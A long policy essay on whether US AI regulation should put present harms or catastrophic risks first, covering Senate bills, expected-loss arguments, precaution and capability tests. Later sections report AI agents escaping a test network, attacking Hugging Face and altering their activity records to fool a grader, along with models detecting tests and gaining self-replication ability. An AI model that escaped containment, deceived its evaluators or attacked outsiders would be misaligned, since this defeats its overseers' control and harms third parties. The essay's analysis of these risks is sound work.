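Republican leader John Thune, fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile looking for a bill that both parties could support. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that one idea was a "duty of care," under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators disagreed over how far to go, and the talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan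 AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said in November that he still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the strictest proposal on September 3. Their bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not available that day. MeriTalk described the bill as introduced, but Sanders' office called it "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar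 to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so. The best models on sale in late 2026 arguably meet that definition already, so a prosecutor could use it against products with hundreds of millions of users. The signatories of the 2025 statement against superintelligence wanted to leave existing chatbots alone. The bill's sponsors would need a narrower definition if they want to ban only future systems.

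### Prospects in the next Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House to override him. A ban on superintelligence is very unlikely to win that many votes. A bill on testing or incident reporting has a better chance, because Republicans have already sponsored several.

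As of December 4, lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should include or whether it should override state laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The leading ideas included independent evaluation, incident reports and a kill switch.

### Can officials judge a model in advance?

None of the House bills would make a developer get permission before every release. Altman had suggested something similar to a Senate committee in May 2023, an agency that would license the most capable models. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would require testing by the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill went to a committee and has not become law.

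Supporters of licensing often compare AI with aircraft. An American manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner for passenger service until it has proved to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design is safe and the FAA has certified it. It seems odd to require less of AI companies whose own leaders warn that the technology could cause human extinction.

The usual objection is that officials know how to test an aircraft but not a frontier model. Engineers can calculate the greatest load a wing should meet in service, then test a real wing to 1.5 times that load. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights what it will do when a million people use it. A model may gain abilities when a customer connects it to new tools, and it may behave better when it recognizes a test. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder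 as models become more powerful.

Aircraft certification is also less reliable than the comparison suggests. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and the agency grounded the plane for 20 months. An AI regulator would depend on company experts at least as heavily. But the crashes are also an argument for giving regulators the power to halt a product's use after approval has failed.

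If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, its fate depends on who has to prove the case. A licensing law would keep it off the market because the developer could not prove it safe, while the FRONTIER Act would leave it on sale because the Secretary could not justify an order. The objection is therefore strong against requiring general proof of safety, which for now would amount to either a ban or a formality. But it also undermines the companies' own assurances, which rely on much the same tests.

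Officials could still check narrower conditions before a release or a risky experiment, such as whether the test environment is really closed, whether the weights are secure, and whether staff can shut the model down. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's test environment was not really closed, and officials could find a hole in a network without understanding how the model works. Orders that follow an incident, like those in the Kill Switch Act, require even less foresight, but they would come too late if the first serious incident were catastrophic.

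## The case for regulating present harms first

People who want governments to deal with present harms first think legislators and regulators, who have limited time and staff, should work on deepfakes, fraud and biased software before turning to disasters that have not happened. They often start from the fact that officials can check whether a nudification site is still online but cannot yet tell in advance whether a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. Some of them think such disasters are possible but less urgent, and others think they are fantasy.

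Advocates of regulating present harms first make four main arguments, in addition to the factual claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. A reader can accept any one of these arguments without accepting the others.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Regulators should start where they can aim a rule and check its effect. They can do this for present harms but not for catastrophes. | Write rules on present harms first |
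| Justice | AI already hurts people with little power. Waiting for a danger that also threatens the powerful treats those people as less important. | Protect today's victims first |
| Accountability | Only people and companies can obey a law or pay damages. Talk of AI as an independent threat hides them. | Regulate what companies are doing now |
| Capture | Safety rules cost large companies proportionally less than small ones. Large companies are asking for rules on catastrophe. | Distrust those rules and make companies pay for the harm they do |

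### Victims and data

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher and co-founder of the startup Adaption, asked in a September 2026 NDTV interview, *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, why people were "so centered on this one future event and not anchored to the evidence." She recalled that Altman had once thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that now looks primitive, was too dangerous to release.

Regulators can measure present harms. Next October, anyone can check how many visits from the EU the ten most popular nudification sites receive. If the number is still near the six million recorded in October 2026, the EU's ban is not working. A large fall would be a good sign, although some users may have hidden their location. Grok's sexualized images could also be counted, and Reuters could check X's promised fix by asking the chatbot for more.

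An older example is a program from the medical records company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, it missed two thirds of cases, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The program is not generative AI, but a rule could require its seller to test it in several hospitals and publish the share of cases it misses.

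The data on present harms are weaker than the argument implies. In 2025 a paper from MIT attracted wide attention by attributing 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, but its authors withdrew it after scrutiny, as Gopal recounts in *Taming 'unsupervised children'*. Still, a legislature can improve the data by requiring companies to report what they know about these harms.

A harder objection to answer is that a danger can be very large and leave no data. Suppose AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to the deaths of a million people. The average toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but there is a 99% chance that no such disaster will happen in the next ten years. A regulator who looked only at recorded victims would spend nothing on preventing it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that research on such risks could take decades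 to mature and that moving too slowly "could mean tolerating high levels of risk." He has since joined Anthropic.

Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody knows the real probability. Someone who instead puts it at one in a million would calculate an average of one death a year, and no record of past events can settle who is right. Karnofsky himself wanted companies to adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them. That is a good reason to require safety frameworks, but a weaker reason to create a licensing system that Congress would struggle to change.

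The incidents of 2026 weakened the premise that catastrophic risk gives regulators nothing specific to regulate. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in studied activity logs and found specific faults to fix. In September, Anthropic published 38 cases of misuse that it said it had stopped, five of them involving biological agents. One user wanted help making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, the user sent them to a competitor. A legislature could respond by requiring developers to warn one another about such requests.

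But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and no one can tell from the number it caught how many it missed or how close any of them came to working. Nor can anyone infer from these cases how likely a catastrophe is. Governments can still measure the results of a rule on present harms much better than those of a rule on catastrophic risks. That is a reason to expect more precise rules on present harms, but not to leave catastrophic risks unregulated.

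### Whose injuries count

Meredith Whittaker gives the best-known version of the argument from justice. She is president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and previously worked at Google and advised the FTC. In a Slate interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she listed people whom AI systems already harm or threaten, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argued that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everyone else do not matter until then.

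Good evidence shows that the harm falls unevenly. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. shewritesai recalls the study in *Warnings Ignored*. The figures are old, but the pattern has continued. Grok's users mostly targeted women and girls in January 2026, whereas the companies that AI agents attacked that summer suffered little damage.

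However, a catastrophe would probably also hit people with little power hardest. In a pandemic, warehouse workers usually can't stay home the way office workers often can. If a cyberattack closes a public hospital, richer patients can go elsewhere. A government that ignores catastrophic risk is therefore not protecting the poor. Whittaker's description also doesn't fit everyone who warns of extinction. Many of them worry about all eight billion people and want governments to act before anyone dies.

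The best argument for regulating present harms first is about political influence. A danger that frightens executives and legislators will attract powerful advocates, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program will not. If the legislature delays a rule for five years, it cannot later protect the people injured in the meantime. This is a strong argument against postponing protection for today's victims to work on catastrophes, but it justifies postponing work on catastrophes only if a government really cannot do both.

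### Who answers for the machine

In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots," and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who fear AI and people who promote it are "two sides of the same coin." They say both groups believe that AI development is inevitable and will produce something autonomous and powerful. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) repeated the passage in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, five days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Gebru similarly argues that people who describe AI as having its own agency are asking "the machine to be ethical" when they should be asking its makers.

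These critics propose fairly concrete rules instead. Whittaker told Davies (2023), in *My concerns are more about people, institutions than the tech*, that European authorities could use the GDPR to ban surveillance-based advertising. Such a ban would deprive AI companies of much of the personal data they rely on and change the largest companies' incentives. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, wrote in a passage quoted by Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" make people lose sight of "where the real power lies."

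In October 2026, Whittaker told the BBC that the United States and China had almost gone to war because of false information from a chatbot, according to Correio Braziliense's *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (2026). CNN had reported that the chatbot, used by American intelligence services, invented information about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear material, and that the United States then prepared a military response. She also linked an American missile strike on a school in Iran to Project Maven, a military AI system for identifying targets. Palantir, which took over the project from Google, replied that there was no evidence its software was responsible.

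If CNN's account is right, the danger came from officials who trusted an unreliable product, not from a machine with aims of its own, and a present failure could cause a catastrophe. The laws on catastrophic risk would do little about such a failure, because the EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

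Calling something dangerous does not excuse its owner, which weakens the accountability argument. Under traditional common law, someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a visitor, however careful the owner was, while the owner of an ordinary dog must pay only if he was careless or knew the dog was dangerous. The law could likewise hold the developers of dangerous AI to a stricter standard. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California already cites the models' danger as a reason to blame the company, and state law bars developers from pleading that an AI acted on its own. At least in court, the events of 2026 weakened the premise that talk of autonomous AI obscures the responsibility of the company behind it.

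Bender and Hanna could answer that words still affect what people investigate. Bender and colleagues recommend an essay by Eryk Salvaggio, "Models Don't Go Rogue," which disputes that OpenAI's models "escaped containment." Saying only that a model escaped leaves out who designed the test and who failed to close the network. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the agents to "talented but unsupervised children." He thought that they had found new ways to do what people had told them to do, and that established security practices could have contained them.

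This is a useful correction, because the company's own decisions are the easiest thing to fix. But Martin's description is incomplete, since the agents also altered records of their activity to fool an automated grader. Bender and Hanna had called the evidence for the scenarios that worry people like Amodei "thin," or even "nonexistent." "Thin" is still a defensible description of the evidence for human extinction, but there is now evidence that AI agents can deceive their developers and attack outsiders nobody told them to attack.

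### Rules that only large companies can afford

According to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that a company as large as Facebook could easily comply with more rules but that a smaller one might struggle. This is because many compliance costs do not depend on sales. A $5 million audit would take 10% of the yearly revenue of a $50 million company, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a $50 billion one. Regulatory capture can therefore happen even when the rules bind the large company too, because they hurt its competitors more.

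Critics aimed this argument at Anthropic after Amodei's September essay. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) complained that he asked for audits but did not mention product liability, which would cost a company more as its products did more damage. In November, Amodei opposed weakening liability. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that if the leading companies slowed down together, they could spend less on training new models without fearing that a rival would overtake them. It compared the plan to a Depression-era proposal by General Electric's president for trade associations that would keep prices high with government help. It also suspected that the rules' real target was cheap, openly available models.

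The critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and even an honest evaluator might hesitate to upset such an important customer.

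The claim that small companies would pay for these rules is the easiest to answer. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the federal rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would not have to pay for an audit. A startup below a threshold based on model size would not need approval, which answers Townhall's worry that Anthropic would clear such a threshold and startups would not.

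Thresholds create problems for a growing company, which takes on all the duties at once when it crosses the line. They also do not resolve the concern about a cartel, since an agreement among the largest companies can hurt customers even if every startup is exempt. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exception for conversations about safety. Congress would have to prevent companies from using it to agree on prices or release dates for commercial reasons.

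Another answer is that many people who warn of catastrophe do not profit from the rules they want. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. In 2026 Robert O'Callahan resigned from a Google DeepMind team working on faster AI chips because he thought AI was already progressing too quickly. thezvi notes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage employees from discussing their fears of extinction in public, which would make little sense if those fears were marketing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that after Amodei's November essay, AI safety experts complained that his proposed law would not stop the most dangerous advances.

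But sincere people can support a rule that benefits insincere ones. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists," after the preachers who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and the bootleggers who made money from the ban. The sincerity of Hinton or O'Callahan is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't help a legislator much in judging whether a particular bill favors Anthropic.

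In Gebru's version of the capture argument, the danger is weak rules, whereas The American Conservative expects burdensome ones. She objects that companies want to police themselves instead of discussing their "faulty, unreliable systems," according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). The voluntary White House accord fits her account better. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, adds that companies can profit from warnings without any regulation, because predictions of imminent superhuman AI are free publicity.

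A draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices, and which leaked in autumn 2026, contains evidence for both sides. It would have overridden some state laws, including on incident reporting, while leaving states free to protect children and whistleblowers. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objected that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state laws. But Anthropic also wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block dangerous models, which could include its own. If the company was trying to capture the federal government, it had had little success by June, when the Trump administration banned exports of its newest models on national security grounds.

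The Hugging Face break-in weakened the claim that the warnings are only marketing, since it led California to sue OpenAI. It did not weaken the premise about compliance costs. The worry about evaluators also remains, because OpenAI had been able to limit what METR investigated.

But regulatory capture is a poor reason to prefer rules on present harms, because those rules can favor large companies just as easily. Zuckerberg was talking about regulating social media, not superintelligence. California's companion chatbot law has no exemption for small companies, while most of SB 53 applies only to large developers. A small chatbot company in California may therefore be burdened more by the chatbot law, which addresses present harms, than by SB 53. Legislators worried about capture would do better to exempt small companies where they safely can, and to have someone other than the developer choose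 its auditor.

### Resilience and the pace of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus less on controlling models and more on preparing society for their effects. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates the invention of an AI method from product development, adoption by users and spread through the economy, each of which takes time. Even after researchers invent a better diagnostic model, a company has to build a product, regulators may have to approve it, and doctors have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI's largest effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

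They recommended resilience as the main defense against catastrophe, which RAND (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For a cyberattack, this could mean patched software, working backups and staff who can run a water plant by hand. For an engineered virus, it could mean early detection and a supply of protective equipment. These measures help regardless of which model the attacker used. The chikungunya case supports them, since the user went to another company after the first one blocked him.

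In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought superintelligence was incoherent as usually described and rejected the possibility of a very fast takeoff. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to try to measure it. They still think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. As evidence that AI has further to go, they point to a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

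They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They put some of the AI industry's strongest critics in the first group, because those critics concentrate on slowing down the models. For example, they argue that if AI finds promising drugs faster, slow trials will delay the benefits, but the next step should be to ask how regulators could make trials faster and still safe.

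But institutions may adopt AI quickly and still be slow to protect themselves from it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that 65% of businesses already use autonomous AI agents. If a power company can install an agent in three months but needs three years to secure it, the company's slowness increases the danger.

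Slow institutions also don't delay someone who doesn't need their permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the model behind them, so no customer had adopted it yet. The break-in weakened the premise that gradual adoption gives society time to prepare, at least for attacks and accidents that start inside a developer's own systems. The premise is still plausible for medicine and much of the job market, where people have to reorganize their work before AI can have its full effect.

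The same incident is also good evidence for resilience, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. According to The American Conservative, the company analyzed the attack with GLM, an openly available Chinese model, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked the cybersecurity work it needed. But the agents were looking for test answers, and the same defenses might not have stopped a group trying to do as much damage as possible.

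A useful law on AI resilience would have to be specific, for example by giving hospitals a deadline for fixing known security holes. When ITPro asked more than 50 experts what "AI resilience" meant, they did not agree, although the OpenAI Foundation had already committed $25 billion to a version of it. Resilience also cannot help with a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense but want it alongside alignment, not in place of it. Anthropic's June framework also combines duties for developers with spending on defenses against biological attacks and cyberattacks, so the two sides disagree more about how far governments can rely on those defenses than about whether to build them.

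## The case for regulating catastrophic risks first

People who want governments to deal with catastrophic risks first are thinking of disasters too large for resilience to absorb. Their argument has four steps:

1. A catastrophe could kill a very large number of people, and the loss might be permanent.
2. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, but the chance is not negligible.
3. The law cannot repair the damage afterwards.
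4. Rules take years to make, while AI's capabilities grow within months.

They conclude that governments should start on these rules now, without waiting for proof of the danger.

It is hard to dispute that some catastrophes could not be repaired. Liability law is little help when the damage exceeds what any company could pay, and no courts would exist after human extinction. Some steps toward a disaster are also irreversible. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

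The EU's experience shows that regulating AI can take years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

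If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 300-fold in 39 months. A legislature that took that long and began work when models could do an hour's task would finish when they could do nearly eight weeks' work. AISI doesn't claim to know whether the trend will last, although two models had already exceeded it by May.

Fast progress is also a reason to distrust rules written early, as the EU found with its compute threshold. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the duties in the statute and letting an agency update the numbers.

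### Expected loss

The expected loss from a danger is the harm it would do multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a billion deaths therefore equals a million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who die on the world's roads each year. The actual death toll would most likely be zero, but the expected loss is a way of deciding how much prevention is worth.

Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk.

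| Chance of a billion deaths | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 0.1 | $100 billion |

American federal agencies usually value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million. By that standard the rule is a bargain if the chance is 1 in 1,000, roughly breaks even at 1 in 100,000 and wastes money at 1 in a million.

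The result depends just as much on how well the rule works. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 but the rule removes only a thousandth of the risk, it prevents 1,000 expected deaths and barely breaks even. A large danger is therefore a good reason to look for rules that would reduce it, but it doesn't show that any particular bill would.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it (Price, 2023). He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as fearmongering.

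One objection is that this principle would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging," after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However small the chance that the mugger is honest, he can promise a reward large enough to make up for it. Price accepts that this is a fair worry in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny." His reply depends on those probabilities being accurate.

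The calculation must also include the benefits a rule would delay. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a rule that delayed it by a year would lead to a million deaths, the same as the expected number from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a billion deaths. A two-week delay would lead to about 38,000 deaths.

A large expected loss also does not show that people harmed by AI today should wait. Price himself wants governments to handle both kinds of risk together, partly because decisions about today's systems limit the choices available later.

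### Estimates of the probability

Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

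Some figures quoted in this debate show how many researchers think a catastrophe is possible, not how likely it is. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A researcher who thinks this possible might still consider it very unlikely.

With eight billion people alive, the experts' estimate of 3% implies 240 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies about 30 million. Even the lower estimate is 380 times the break-even probability in the table. If either estimate is roughly right, a rule that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth far more than $10 billion.

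Critics doubt that such numbers mean anything. AI has never caused a disaster on this scale, so there is no record to calculate from, and nobody has a tested theory of how AI systems fail. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that expressing it as a percentage makes it look more exact than it is. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who takes existential risk seriously, also warns about such estimates in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), because data on unprecedented events are scarce or unreliable.

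Price replies that people often have to act on rough estimates. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had a long record of launches to work from. Shuttles were eventually lost on two of 135 missions, so the engineers were about right. But the engineers could test the parts that might fail, while someone estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 has to guess how systems that nobody has built will behave.

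Price also borrows a standard from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The limit is very strict if each release of a frontier model counts as one, but it would allow 100 catastrophes a day if each chatbot conversation counts and people have a billion of them a day.

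The critics are probably right that a legislator can learn very little from the difference between 0.38% and 3%. But the same doubt applies to the claim that the danger can be ignored. In the example above, anyone who makes that claim has to be confident that the chance is below about 1 in 100,000, and no method can establish that either.

### Precaution and the standard of proof

Cost-benefit analysis, the usual way to judge a regulation, multiplies each outcome by its probability and compares the totals. Lawmakers who don't trust the probabilities can use the precautionary principle instead. Its best-known version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 environmental summit. The declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures."

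Courts already apply this principle outside environmental law. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld rules on electronic cigarettes although scientists were still unsure how harmful the products were. Druzin and colleagues quote the court's view that the EU had to act once it knew of "serious scientific information alleging the existence of potential risks."

A stronger version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe. A 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic placed this burden on governments that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers, who know more about their products than any official does, to bear the same burden. They concede that this reading of the principle lacks enough international support, and the International Court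 of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 case about pulp mills. Like licensing, reversing the burden has the drawback that it would amount to a ban on frontier models for now.

The legal scholar John McGinnis rejects precaution for AI. He argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial while experts don't agree that it poses an existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more. He draws on *Laws of Fear*, a 2005 book by Cass Sunstein, who later oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House. Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle would forbid everything, because every choice carries some risk, including the choice to regulate.

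But Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. In the passages that Druzin and colleagues cite, he accepts precaution against "a potentially catastrophic risk to which probabilities cannot be assigned" and recommends a large margin of safety. He calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. It is awkward for critics who say that no method can supply the probability of an AI catastrophe, because the principle covers risks of that kind.

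The exception doesn't justify every proposal. Sunstein wanted regulators to choose the least costly way of achieving their goal. If a closed test network and an outside inspection would prevent most accidents, his principle supports those measures over a ban on training new models. The principle also needs some threshold of plausibility, because otherwise people could use it to justify any regulation by claiming a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely (a problem known as Pascal's mugging).

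A government that waits for proof of a catastrophic risk may get it only when the disaster happens. Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, made this point about climate change in 1991, on behalf of small island states that rising seas might cover: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Climate scientists could measure the warming as it happened. How well the comparison fits AI depends on whether smaller failures will come before a large one. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some will, so governments that wait may still get some evidence, but they can't tell from a small failure how much time is left before a large one.

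How much proof to demand also depends on which mistake is worse. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, contrasts hospitals with criminal courts. An emergency room treats many people with chest pain as if they might be having a heart attack, although most are not having one, because sending the wrong person home can kill. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to convict fewer innocent ones. An AI law could use both standards, requiring modest evidence to order a test or a report and much better evidence to shut down a company's product.

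### What tests of dangerous abilities show

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud as strong. It finds little real-world experience with catastrophic and existential risks, so the evidence on them comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert opinion.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in their February 2026 report that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage cyberattacks. They knew of no real attack that AI had conducted from start to finish, although one developer had reported an intrusion in which its model did 80 to 90% of the work.

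That judgment was soon out of date. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. A typical run with the newer of the two took about 15 hours and cost about $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

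AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was trying to stop them. The software lacked recent updates, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. It also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test is good evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper and need less skill, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a cyberattack that kills thousands of people. That chance also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how quickly the victims recover.

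**Biological misuse.** The UK's AISI found that people without expert training were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had AI help as when they had only the internet. Novices with AI help also succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported in December 2025. These results are more worrying than those of earlier studies, most of which found little or no effect.

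Even so, someone with a good plan must get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody knows how much these obstacles still protect the public. Researchers cannot test this directly, because helping volunteers make a real weapon could break national laws and treaties, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Specialized AI tools for biology are a further worry. One survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

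**Loss of control** has the weakest evidence and the widest disagreement. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think it is implausible, while others think human extinction is possible. The experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will use them.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every area AISI tested. These areas include some of the abilities a system would need to escape control, such as copying itself to other computers, where the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside a laboratory, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computers. It had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted.

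The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, studied the Hugging Face incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal the developer did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

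Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may score well because its training data included the answers, then do badly at the same task in a real office. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is less reassuring than it used to be.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had to publish an update to their first report within the year. In February 2026 Bengio said that AI was still improving much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

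### Would people have many chances to intervene?

Some critics accept that a superintelligent system could be dangerous but think people would have plenty of opportunities to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call these "checkpoints." The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a computer that would be malevolent, all-powerful and impossible to switch off is "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would want to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and people could reconsider at many points before building one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

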